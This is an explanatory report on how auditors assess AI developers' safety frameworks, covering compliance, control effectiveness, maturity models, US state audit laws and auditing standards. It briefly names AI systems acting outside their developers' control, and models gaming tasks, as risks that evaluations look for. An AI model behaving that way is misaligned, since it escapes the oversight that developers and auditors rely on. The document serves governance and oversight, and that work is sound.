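# How auditors assess AI developers' safety frameworks, and whether they should rely on the developers' own risk assessments

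## What is a safety framework, and what can an audit of one establish?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI systems. These are mostly risks that could harm many people at once, such as AI help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems acting outside their developer's control. By 2025 twelve companies had published a framework, many of them after the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting on AI safety held in 2024. Companies use different names for these policies, including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

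An audit is an independent examination of whether something is as claimed, judged against stated criteria. Outside accountants have audited companies' financial statements for generations, and listed companies commonly also have internal auditors, who examine the company's risk management and report to the board. AI developers have mostly checked themselves. They write their own frameworks, run most of the tests on their models and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Governments have begun to ask for outside checks. An auditor must decide how much of the developer's judgement to accept as evidence, and that depends a good deal on what the audit has to establish.

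### What a framework contains

A developer usually begins its safety framework with a list of risk categories. For each category, it describes capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make the existing precautions insufficient if a model had them. A threshold for biology might be the ability to give an untrained person substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer then says which safeguards it will have in place once a model reaches the threshold. It also says who decides whether a model has reached it, who approves a release and who can stop one.

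*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes how these parts should fit together. The developer first states a risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm that it will accept. It then picks measurable proxies for the level of risk ("key risk indicators") and for how well its safeguards work ("key control indicators"). If-then rules link the two, so that if a risk indicator crosses its threshold, the matching control indicator must reach a set level. The developer must justify each pairing by explaining how the harm would come about. If it cannot reach the required level of control, it pauses development or deployment.

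Safeguards include security measures, which keep outsiders from stealing a model and the model from copying itself outside the developer's systems, and filters and usage monitoring, which limit what users can do with it. If these are insufficient, the developer may need affirmative evidence of safety, such as a safety case, a structured argument that a system poses acceptable risk.

Published frameworks are looser than this scheme, and the median one scored 18% when Stelling and colleagues graded them. Developers write that they "may consider" a step, or will take it "as appropriate", even for decisions as serious as pausing development. It is often unclear who makes the final decision.

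A safety framework is a standing policy that covers many models, including some that do not yet exist. A risk assessment made under that framework is a judgement, with reasons and evidence, about how likely and how severe a harm is, usually from one model at one time. For example, a developer might conclude that its newest model, with its present filters, adds very little to the chance of a biological attack. Illinois's new AI law requires large developers to publish a framework and update it every year, and to separately summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026).

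### Four questions for an auditor

An auditor who examines a developer's risk management can ask four things:

- Adequacy: if the developer followed its framework, would risk stay acceptable?
- Compliance: does the developer do what the framework says?
- Control effectiveness: do the controls, meaning the measures that prevent, detect or limit harm, work in practice?
- Correctness: is the developer's conclusion about the risk right?

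Each needs its own standard and its own evidence. An auditor checks compliance against the developer's text, largely using records such as dated test results, sign-offs and minutes. Adequacy has to be judged against an outside standard, which Stelling and colleagues took from a scheme that draws on aviation, nuclear power and banking. To find out whether a control works, someone has to try it or watch it in use. Correctness is the most demanding to assess, because the auditor must form a view of the risk itself.

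A "yes" to one question does not imply a "yes" to the next. Suppose a developer's framework says that before releasing any model able to help an untrained person make a pathogen, the developer will install a filter that blocks requests for such help, and a safety committee will approve the release. The auditor compares this with practice elsewhere and finds it adequate. But the records show that the product team released such a model three days before the committee met, so the developer did not comply with its framework.

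Suppose instead that the committee met first and the filter was running on launch day. Six weeks later, users discover a way of phrasing requests that the filter misses. Nobody updates the filter because the framework has no requirement to update it, so the developer still complies even though the control does not work.

Suppose, finally, that the filter holds up against every attempt by skilled testers to get past it, and the developer concludes that its model is very unlikely to contribute to an attack. That conclusion may still be wrong, because the risk assessment left out two ways the model could be used without the filter. Staff can run it internally without the filter, and so could anyone who stole its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

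Auditors have reason to test the control and check the risk assessment even after finding that a framework is adequate and that the developer follows it in full. If "adequate" means that the framework would keep risk acceptable when followed, then those two findings are enough, provided they are correct. But auditors judge adequacy in advance and on paper, assuming that filters of this kind stop most attempts and that the framework covers the main routes to harm. The further checks test whether those assumptions hold. In the example, the unfiltered internal copy shows that the auditor was wrong to find the framework adequate.

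A finding that a developer broke its safety framework does not show that its model is dangerous, either. The developer that launched on Monday broke its own rule, but it may still have been right that the model was harmless if the model had too little knowledge of biology to help anyone do harm.

Vague wording makes compliance especially hard to assess. If a developer promises to consider a pause "as appropriate", an auditor may find no evidence that it paused or even discussed pausing, and still have no breach to report. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it difficult to tell whether a planned response is adequate and whether the developer has kept its commitments.

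### Design, operation and degrees of assurance

Auditors divide the effectiveness of a control into two parts. Design effectiveness is whether the control would prevent or detect the harm if people operated it as described. Operating effectiveness is whether people consistently operated it that way over a period. For example, a developer might have a monitor that flags suspicious use of a model for a human analyst. An auditor can judge the monitor's design from the rules that trigger a flag and a few trial runs. To judge its operation, the auditor might sample flags from the past six months and check whether an analyst opened each one, how soon, and what happened next.

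Security auditing already works this way. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant examines a company's information security. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose security certifications of this sort.

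The same authors define assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. Auditing standards recognise two degrees, reasonable and limited. Reasonable assurance is high but never absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to state, for instance, that the release gate operated effectively throughout the year. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, often mainly interviews and a review of documents, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the gate had failed. This is much weaker, but a developer can describe either as "independently assured" in a press release. For audits of AI developers, a proposed four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels grades how much confidence an audit gives.

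### Who does the checking

Many large organisations divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The first line is the staff whose work involves the risk. At an AI developer, these are the teams that train, test and release models and operate the safeguards. The second line is the staff who oversee risk, such as risk managers and compliance officers. They set limits for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two. It reports to the board, and this protects it from pressure by the managers whose work it examines. Outside auditors and regulators are not part of any line.

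Unless a company outsources its internal audit, its internal auditors are on its payroll, so they are independent of management but not of the company. But they should get unrestricted access to internal information, which Gomez and colleagues argue allows deeper and more continuous checking than most outsiders can manage. However, access to an AI developer's technical material raises the risk of a leak, and frequent audits slow down development teams.

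Gomez and colleagues also sort audits by what the auditor examines, and their levels match the four questions fairly well. In a governance-level audit, the auditor examines board oversight, release gates and escalation, where most evidence of compliance lies. In a system-level audit, the auditor examines access controls, logging, monitoring and incident response in live use to learn whether controls operate. In a model-level audit, the auditor examines dangerous capabilities and whether the developer's tests measure them properly, which bears most directly on whether a risk assessment is correct. Findings about governance stay valid for some time because governance structures seldom change, but findings about a model go out of date quickly as users invent new ways around its safeguards and developers change its architecture.

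Outside checks have focused mainly on models. At the end of 2025, developers were commissioning specialists such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular to test particular capabilities and safeguards. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance over governance, organisational controls or compliance with safety frameworks.

Model tests alone do not settle the correctness question. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. He also thought there was strong evidence that current systems are not gaming their tasks to pursue some goal beyond the task, so he was not dismissing evaluations altogether.

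### What current rules have auditors answer

Legislators and governments have so far directed auditors mainly to check whether developers are complying and whether their controls work. None of the main rules in place by December 2026 appears to require an auditor to state whether a developer's conclusion about risk is correct.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement and publish a framework, but it does not use auditors. It leaves the Attorney General to determine whether a developer has complied. Stelling and colleagues report that developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The risk of a fine for breaking a precise promise seems likely to encourage developers to make vague ones.

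New York's amended RAISE Act follows the same template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. It too relies on the state's attorney general and does not require audits. People who suffer harm cannot sue under the California, New York or Illinois law, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

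Illinois went further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the audit requirement begins a year later. A developer's first violation can cost it as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

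Accounts of what the Illinois auditor must examine differ somewhat. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) refers to safety audits of AI models, which suggests that the auditor examines the models themselves. According to a more specific summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor tests compliance with the developer's framework and may have no financial interest in the developer, and a summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. This matches the description by Levi and colleagues, and compliance is the safer reading.

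It also helps explain an apparent contradiction in the NPR report, which said that no law mandated third-party evaluations even though Illinois had already passed its law. If an evaluation means testing a model, an Illinois compliance audit need not include one. An auditor could meet the duty by confirming that the developer ran the tests it had promised, without repeating any of them.

California added two laws on September 9, 2026, and both concern the supply of auditors more than the demand for them. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses internal controls, processes or systems "necessary for compliance with state law". SB 53 requires developers to implement their frameworks, so such an audit could presumably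 cover both compliance and the effectiveness of controls. To be designated, however, an organisation must show expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which is closer to the correctness question, and it need not conduct legal compliance audits to register.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations. Those that do may pay market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat a completed audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

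According to CIO Dive, the companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, reports that only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit. The law governs who may audit but does not set any of the four questions.

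In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they meet the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, under which they supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. According to Gomez and colleagues, Commitment 8 of the Code requires a signatory to allocate responsibility for giving its board, or an equivalent body, assurance about whether the company's processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. Of all these rules, this one comes closest to requiring someone to answer the adequacy question. But the signatory chooses who does the work, which could be internal audit or an outside firm, and the results go to the board, not the public.

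The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the broadest backing among American developers but the least legal force. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to run controls on its models, have an internal team check them, work with an external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee receive the reports. This structure resembles the three lines with an outside auditor added, although the signatories did not specify whether the internal team is an oversight function or internal audit.

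The external auditor's task is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", in wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). This is the control effectiveness question, but it mostly covers whether controls operate effectively rather than whether they are well designed. The developer decides what a control is intended to do, so a filter built to stop only crude requests is operating as intended if it stops them.

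The signatories also left open who may do the auditing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that they named no common auditor or single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that without rules on qualifications and conflicts of interest, two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but an existing arrangement illustrates her concern. Anthropic has given evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture access like that of its own employees, and NPR reports that Accenture also works with Anthropic to promote its products to businesses.

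According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with the administration on December 3 to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. An auditor could therefore start work a month before those standards exist. The companies also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date to review compliance with the accord.

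Congress may still change the state rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in several areas, including third-party audits. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released an outline of a revised version that would let more protective state laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of that month. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028, so Congress has about a year to decide whether they go ahead.

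## How do auditors grade the maturity of an organisation's risk management?

Auditors grade a developer's risk maturity, which is how fully the organisation defines its risk management, practises it and uses it in decisions. They do this by comparing what people in the organisation do with the levels described in a maturity model. The aim is to find out how the developer handles risk in general, which auditors may not learn from checking one release decision against its framework.

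The Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), a British body for accountants in public services, tells auditors to start by grading the maturity of an organisation's risk management. The reason, according to CIPFA's *Internal Audit’s Role in Evaluating Risk Management*, is that auditors can have more confidence in an organisation's ability to protect itself when its risk management is well established and part of normal work.

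### From software to risk management

Maturity models come from software engineering. In the late 1980s the US Department of Defense wanted to know which contractors could deliver software reliably, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed what became the Capability Maturity Model, which had five levels: initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimising. At the initial level, a project succeeds because of a few talented people, and the next project may fail if they leave. At the higher levels, teams share a process, measure it and use the measurements to improve it. The model let buyers judge a contractor by its process before seeing the product.

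Risk managers borrowed the software model's structure and often its wording. The *Treasury Risk Maturity Assessment Tool* (2020), from the treasury of the Australian state of New South Wales, has five levels, from "fundamental" to "advanced". An agency at the second level, "repeatable", has an established process but little documentation, and still relies on individuals. The labels for the higher levels, such as "predictable process" and "continuously improving process", also appear in the software model.

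The same name can refer to different levels on different scales. "Repeatable" is level 2 for NSW Treasury but level 3 on a scale by Steven Minsky, the founder of a risk software company, according to TechTarget's *Explaining risk maturity models and how they work*. David Hillson's well-known scale has only four levels. A developer that calls its risk management "repeatable" or "level 3" therefore tells outsiders little unless it also names the scale.

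Internal audit departments also have maturity scales, but these grade the department itself, not the organisation's risk management. *Benchmarking Internal Audit Maturity* (Abdolmohammadi, D'Onza and Sarens) uses a 2015 survey of more than 2,500 heads of internal audit to compare departments on matters such as staff skills, training, technology and quality checks. In the survey, 55% of the heads thought their department was fully or almost fully aligned with the organisation's strategic plan. At the top level of the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Maturity Analysis Framework, template and example*, an audit function uses advanced analytics to deliver "predictive insights", although, according to a note on the template, nobody has validated its content.

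An audit department can do well on such a scale while the organisation around it manages risk badly. At the lowest stage in *Assessing the Risk Management Process*, a 2019 guide from the global Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the auditors may be the only people who know how to assess risks. An AI developer with an excellent audit department could be in this position if its executives never look at a risk assessment before a release.

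### The five levels of risk-based internal auditing

British auditors commonly use a five-level scale from a method called risk-based internal auditing. According to the Chartered IIA's *Risk based internal auditing*, the method dates from 2005 and links audit work to the organisation's own risk management. In the first stage, auditors assess how mature that risk management is and how reliable management's information about risk is. The right-hand column below applies the levels to an AI developer.

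| Level | How the organisation manages risk | What an auditor might find at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk naive | It has no formal approach. | Engineers talk about dangers over lunch, but nobody keeps a list of them. |
| 2. Risk aware | Separate teams manage risk in their own ways. | The biology and security teams each keep a list, and they disagree about what "high risk" means. |
| 3. Risk defined | It has a policy and a stated risk appetite, and staff know about both. | The board has approved a limit on acceptable risk, and team leaders can say what it is. |
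| 4. Risk managed | The whole organisation uses one approach. | Every team scores risks in the same way, and the scores reach the executives. |
| 5. Risk enabled | Risk management is part of everyday operations. | Product managers change launch plans because of a risk assessment, without safety staff having to press them. |

Risk appetite, the level of risk an organisation is willing to accept, serves much the same purpose as the risk tolerance in a safety framework. Griffiths, in *Risk based internal auditing*, argues that a board should approve its appetite in the same terms that managers use to score risks, usually likelihood and consequence, so that anyone can see whether a given risk exceeds the appetite. He concedes that this is complex and that boards may be reluctant to be so exact.

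In a 2013 survey that CIPFA cites, 45% of heads of internal audit rated their own organisation at level 3 or below. An organisation's level affects how far auditors can use management's risk assessment in place of their own.

### Three models compared

CIPFA's model uses the same five levels, but the auditor grades eight elements separately. These are leadership and ownership, structure and roles, identifying risks, prioritising them, responding to them, monitoring, risks shared with partners, and embedding risk management in ordinary work. For each element, CIPFA lists questions to ask and documents to collect. Under structure and roles, for instance, the auditor asks whether the governing body's papers and minutes show that it considered risk when it made decisions. The auditor then marks three grades on a grid: where the organisation is now, where it wants to be in a year, and where in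 three years or more.

The IIA's example model keeps the names of the software levels and applies them to culture, governance and process. At stage 1, the rest of the organisation treats risk as the auditors' responsibility. At stage 4, executives have built risk into strategic planning and told staff what the risk appetite is. By stage 5, managers' pay and goals depend partly on how they handle risk. The IIA notes that an organisation's culture may be at a different stage from its governance or process.

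These stages do not match the British levels exactly. On the British scale, an organisation needs a defined risk appetite to reach level 3. In the IIA's sample descriptions, the board of a stage 3 organisation may have defined its appetite only "vaguely", and a clear, well-understood appetite comes at stage 4. A developer whose board had approved one vague sentence about acceptable risk could therefore be placed at stage 3 by the IIA's descriptions but only at level 2 on the British scale.

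The Victorian Managed Insurance Authority (VMIA), which insures the government of the Australian state of Victoria, leaves less to judgement. Under VMIA's *Guide to the risk maturity model* (2020), a public agency answers yes-or-no questions about itself. The questions are grouped under 36 statements, divided equally among three topics (framework, culture and process) and three stages (evolving, embedding and optimising). Each topic is worth 300 points, and a program converts the total to a percentage.

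Yes-or-no answers make it easy to compare agencies with each other and from year to year, but the score depends heavily on how much weight each stage carries. The VMIA gives 180 of each topic's 300 points to the evolving stage, because it regards that stage as the foundation for every agency. To earn these points, an agency must document its approach, tailor it to its circumstances and review it, and its leaders must show their commitment. The statement that the agency has implemented its framework belongs to the embedding stage, so an agency could score 60% without earning any points for putting the framework into practice.

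### How an auditor arrives at a grade

The auditor starts by choosing criteria. If the board and senior management have already set adequate criteria, the IIA tells auditors to use them. If not, auditors work out criteria with management or the board, and may draw on laws and good practice elsewhere. Auditors of an AI developer also need an outside scale, because a developer graded only against its own safety framework could improve its grade by promising less.

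Auditors then review documents and conduct interviews. The documents include policies, statements of risk appetite, management's risk assessments and the minutes of the board and its committees. The IIA also suggests business cases for large projects, since people often mention risks there that never reach the official list. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be the plan for a big training run. In interviews, board members and executives can describe how decisions are supposed to work, but they give little detail and may see the culture differently from everyone else. Line managers know more about daily practice. The IIA points out that if they are too busy to take part, that may be a sign that risk management is a low priority.

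The auditor then looks for evidence that people follow the written procedures. For each of its questions, CIPFA wants auditors to test both how the arrangements are designed and how they are applied in practice. The IIA suggests tracking how far risk reports get within the organisation, and tracing a breach of a risk limit from its discovery to its resolution. It also suggests reading past ethics investigations to learn whether managers punished anyone for raising a risk. At an AI developer, an auditor could pick one test result that crossed a capability threshold and find out who received it, how soon, what they decided and what changed in the model or its safeguards.

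The auditor uses this evidence to grade each element. A cautious approach is to give the highest level whose features the auditor has seen in practice, ignoring features that appear only in a policy. Because the level descriptions are short and leave room for judgement, two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company is "aware" or "defined". The auditor therefore writes down the reason for each grade so that someone else can challenge it.

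Finally, the auditor presents a profile to senior management and the board. It shows the grade for each element next to the level the organisation wants to reach, with recommendations for reaching it.

### What AI-specific models add

General maturity models have no separate element for technical testing, where AI developers put much of their safety effort. An auditor can take one from the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that the US standards agency NIST published in 2023. Its four functions are govern (establish policies, roles and culture), map (work out how people will use a system and whom it might harm), measure (test for those risks and track them) and manage (decide what to do about them).

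Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2024) built a maturity model on this guidance in *Evolving AI Risk Management*. Evaluators score statements about a company's practices from 1 to 5, based on how much of the relevant activity the company covers, how robustly it does the work, and how diverse the people are whose views it considers. The model lowers the score of a company that tests only some of its systems, or that never asks anyone outside the engineering team what could go wrong, whereas a general model could give that company credit for having a testing process.

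NIST wrote its guidance for all kinds of AI, including systems that screen job applicants or approve loans, and much of it concerns harms such as unfair treatment and loss of privacy. To grade the developer of a very capable model, an auditor would need to add questions about dangerous capabilities and the theft of model weights. Stelling and colleagues used criteria that cover severe risks more directly, but they graded published frameworks, from which an auditor can learn little about what happens inside the company.

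### A worked example

A hypothetical AI developer has an excellent evaluation team. The team tests every major model for its ability to help with biological and cyber attacks, writes down its methods, repeats important tests and invites outside specialists to criticise its work. The company has also published a safety framework with capability thresholds. However, the board has never stated how much risk it will accept, and the four executives who meet to approve each release keep no minutes.

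An auditor grades the company on CIPFA's eight elements and adds a ninth, capability evaluation, from NIST's "measure" function.

| Element | What the auditor finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership and ownership | The chief executive backs the framework in public. The board has set no risk tolerance. | 2 |
| Structure and roles | The framework names a head of safety. Two executives disagree about whether she can block a release. | 2 |
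| Identifying risks | Specialists update a company-wide list of ways to misuse a model before each major release. | 4 |
| Capability evaluation | The team uses the same written methods for every major model and reports the results to all executives. | 4 |
| Prioritising risks | A written policy explains how to rate risks as high, medium or low, but some teams do not use it. | 3 |
| Responding to risks | The framework links safeguards to thresholds. Nobody has recorded why the safeguards are sufficient. | 3 |
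| Monitoring | Analysts watch all products for misuse, and trend reports reach the executives every month. | 4 |
| Partners | Contracts with cloud providers and resellers cover security and misuse, and staff check them every quarter. | 4 |
| Embedding in decisions | The auditor finds no release that a risk assessment changed. | 1 |

Although the company has published a framework, it does not meet the description of level 3 for leadership, because no one has decided how much risk may remain once the safeguards are in place. Without that decision, the framework's thresholds do not determine which test result should stop a release. When the auditor asks three executives which result would make them stop one, they give three different answers.

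The grade in the last row depends on the missing records. The auditor asks for any release in the past two years that the executives delayed, restricted or changed because of a test result. They remember one, but the launch calendar shows no change of date and no message from that month mentions the result. The executives may have considered the risk carefully every time, but the auditor cannot tell whether they did or simply approved the releases, so the grade stays at 1.

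The nine grades average exactly 3, or "risk defined". A board member who saw only this average would think that the company had defined its risk appetite, when it has not.

Averages mislead in this way because strong grades offset weak ones, even though the elements cannot replace one another. A test that uncovers a dangerous ability reduces harm only if someone acts on the result. The grades are also only ranks, and there is no reason to think that the step from 1 to 2 is the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The VMIA's percentage has the same weakness, since an agency with full marks for framework and process and none for culture would score 67%. But the VMIA also shows agencies their results for each topic and for each of ten government requirements. One of these requirements is a defined risk appetite, so our developer's gap would at least be visible there. An auditor who must give a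 single figure can print the lowest grade beside it.

The auditor might set a one-year target of level 3 for leadership, structure and embedding. The board would approve a risk tolerance, and the executives would record each release decision with their reasons. The tolerance needs careful wording, because the IIA warns that managers may read a stated limit on losses as an amount they are meant to use up, and take more risk than they otherwise would. The company's internal auditors should not choose the tolerance, since CIPFA considers that deciding an organisation's risk appetite would compromise their independence.

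### Two objections to the levels

Critics of maturity models say the levels reward paperwork. The VMIA's weights show that this can happen, and its examples of evidence include newsletters and memos announcing the framework to staff. A developer could move up a level by hiring a good policy writer, without making its models any safer.

Defenders can reply that an organisation needs more than documents to reach the higher levels. The IIA says that a company whose managers only tick boxes is unlikely to reach the point where risk information affects decisions and pay. It suggests that auditors ask themselves, "If no policies existed, how would management operate?" The defenders' reply is good when an auditor traces real decisions, as in the example, but much weaker when an organisation fills in a questionnaire about itself, because it can easily answer "yes" even when that isn't true.

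Auditors using a maturity model might also grade a small laboratory too low if it makes careful decisions but writes little down. They can partly correct for this by looking for other traces of a decision, such as a postponed launch, a change to a filter's settings, or matching accounts from people interviewed separately. Still, when executives decide whether to release a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the lack of a record is itself a fault, because their successors cannot learn from the decision and nobody can check whether the reasons were sound.

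Another objection is that the top level does not suit everyone. Managers often complain that risk assessments take too much time, and a charity with ten staff would gain little from a system designed for a bank. The models' publishers mostly agree with this objection. The IIA writes that "a solid 2 or 3 may be acceptable" and lets each organisation choose its own best level, and the VMIA tells agencies that the exercise is "not about climbing a ladder".

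Letting each organisation choose its own maturity level makes sense when it bears most of the consequences of its own mistakes, but a severe failure at an AI developer would harm many people who have no say in what the company spends on preventing one. CIPFA's approach suits AI developers better. CIPFA recommends weighing costs and benefits for each part of an organisation. It expects nearly every part of a public service to need level 3, and thinks the parts that deal with major risks are the most likely to need level 5. At an AI developer, those parts would include the teams that evaluate dangerous capabilities, protect model weights and approve releases. Parts with little effect on major risks, such as the travel office, could stay at level 2.

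A grade can also fall. In *Risk Maturity Models*, Antonucci lists the belief that organisations always progress, and never slip back or stand still, as a misunderstanding. An AI developer that doubles its staff in a year, or loses the people who built its evaluation team, may no longer deserve last year's grade, even if every policy is still in force.

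## When do auditors rely on management's own risk assessment, and when do they test?

Internal auditors rely on management's risk assessment when the organisation manages risk well, and they use it mainly to decide what to audit. Financial auditors, who examine a company's accounts from outside, give the company's own checks no credit until they have tested them. Both professions have written rules about this, but not with AI developers in mind.

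### Internal audit's rule

Managers usually keep their risk assessments in a risk register, which lists the organisation's risks with a score, an owner and a response for each. In risk-based internal auditing, how auditors use this register depends on the maturity level of the organisation's risk management. At levels 4 and 5, "risk managed" and "risk enabled", they plan their audits from it. At lower levels, they treat it as unreliable and work from other sources, such as interviews, earlier audits and incident records. At level 3, teams may still score risks differently, so a minor risk that one team described in detail can rank above a serious one that another team never wrote down.

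According to CIPFA, auditors need to rely on their own risk assessment in a risk-naive organisation but can rely on management's in a risk-enabled one. Few organisations are at either end of this scale, so CIPFA expects most auditors to combine the two assessments. In the Chartered IIA's *Management of risk still in need of improvement survey shows*, which covers more than 200 heads of internal audit, 4% rated their organisation "enabled" and 56% "managed". By their own account, about 60% could therefore plan audits from management's risk register.

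The IIA says that in the least mature organisations, compliance, legal and operational teams may rely on internal audit's risk assessments. CIPFA wants auditors to help managers identify risks at this stage, but regards that as closer to consultancy than auditing. Auditors who helped manage risk day to day would later have to judge their own work.

Even in a mature organisation, auditors who use the register to plan their work still check whether the controls justify its risk scores. Suppose an AI developer's register lists the theft of model weights as its most serious danger, but scores the remaining risk as low because access controls are strong. The auditors accept that theft matters and put access controls at the top of their plan, but they test the controls before accepting the low score. They find that forty former employees still have working accounts.

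The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025) explains why auditors need more than managers' own risk scores. Managers often think mainly about residual risk, the risk that remains after controls are applied. Auditors also need to estimate inherent risk, the risk the organisation would face without those controls. If auditors planned only from residual scores, they would tend to skip the controls that managers trust most, including any that work less well than managers believe.

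This limits what the maturity rule can justify at an AI developer. In a risk report, a developer typically concludes that the remaining risk from a model is acceptable. That is a claim about residual risk, so internal auditors would test the controls behind it even in a risk-enabled organisation.

### What the internal audit standards require

Internal auditors have had to conform to the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) since January 9, 2025, according to the Chartered IIA's *New IPPF and global internal audit standards*. Standard 9.4 requires the head of internal audit to base the audit plan on a documented assessment of the organisation's strategies, objectives and risks, carried out at least once a year. The assessment draws on input from the board and senior management and on the head of audit's own understanding of how the organisation manages risk. In an organisation that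 changes quickly, the plan may need monthly updates.

Under the guidance on Standard 9.4, auditors should rely on management's information about risks only if they have concluded that the organisation's risk management processes are effective. The IIA uses "must" for requirements and "should" for preferred practice, so the yearly assessment is compulsory, but this condition for reliance is, strictly speaking, only recommended.

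Under the same guidance, if there are too few auditors to assess every risk each year, the head of audit may need to rely more on sources such as management's risk assessments. This is practical, but a shortage of auditors is not evidence that management's assessments are right. An AI developer's internal audit team might have nobody who understands biological weapons or machine learning, and it would then rely most on management for the risks that could do the most harm.

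Standard 9.5 covers relying on checks done by others, such as the company's compliance staff or an outside laboratory. The head of internal audit must coordinate with them, consider using their work, and document the reasons for any reliance, but remains responsible for the conclusions. The IIA suggests looking at the other party's conflicts of interest, reporting lines, qualifications and methods, and at whether the evidence supports the findings. If the work falls short, internal auditors can retest it or do their own work.

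For example, an outside laboratory might test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The internal auditors may be unable to repeat the test, but they can find out who paid for it, whether the developer could edit the report and whether the laboratory tested the version the developer released. If the laboratory had two days to test an early version, the auditors have little reason to rely on a reassuring result.

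The IIA also recommends an assurance map, a grid that shows the organisation's main risks and who checks each one. Gomez and colleagues found little outside assurance of governance, so for many AI developers the map would probably list several checkers for dangerous capabilities but few for board oversight or release decisions.

CIPFA's minimum, at every level of maturity, is that internal auditors critically review management's assessment. They check that it covers risks beyond those managers naturally focus on and accounts for weaknesses found in earlier audits. If it is incomplete or flawed, they add or revise risks, change the audit plan to match, and discuss the changes with management and the audit committee.

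Auditors can rely on one part of an organisation's work and not another, because maturity varies within an organisation. The hypothetical developer in the maturity example earned level 4 for identifying risks but level 1 for considering them in decisions. Its auditors could start from the specialists' list of ways to misuse a model, compare it with recent incidents and add anything missing. They would not have the same reason to rely on the executives' belief that the risk of each release was acceptable.

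### The financial auditor's equation

Financial auditors ask how likely they are to approve accounts that are materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to affect the decisions of someone who uses them. They call this audit risk. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies, and the PCAOB's *AS 1101* divides audit risk into three components:

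- Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would contain a material error if the company had no controls over it.
- Control risk is the chance that the company's controls would fail to prevent such an error or catch it in time.
- Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own procedures would then miss it.

Auditors usually write the relationship as a product:

Audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

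The auditor chooses an acceptable audit risk, assesses the first two components and works out how much detection risk is left. With a target of 5% and inherent risk at 100%, the results are:

| Control risk | Detection risk allowed | What the auditor's own procedures must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (untested controls) | 5% | Catch 95 of every 100 material errors |
| 50% | 10% | Catch 90 of every 100 |
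| 20% | 25% | Catch 75 of every 100 |

Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, evidence that control risk is low ordinarily allows auditors to do less other work than they would have needed. If controls over payments work well, for instance, the auditor can examine fewer invoices.

Under AS 1101, an auditor who plans to rely on controls, and so to set control risk below the maximum, must test them first. A well-written policy or a finance director's assurance is not enough. Testing controls takes time, so an auditor may decide to leave control risk at the maximum and examine more invoices instead.

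Auditors must test the most serious risks directly, however good the controls are. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13* (now AS 2301) requires detailed tests that respond specifically to "significant risks", which include all fraud risks.

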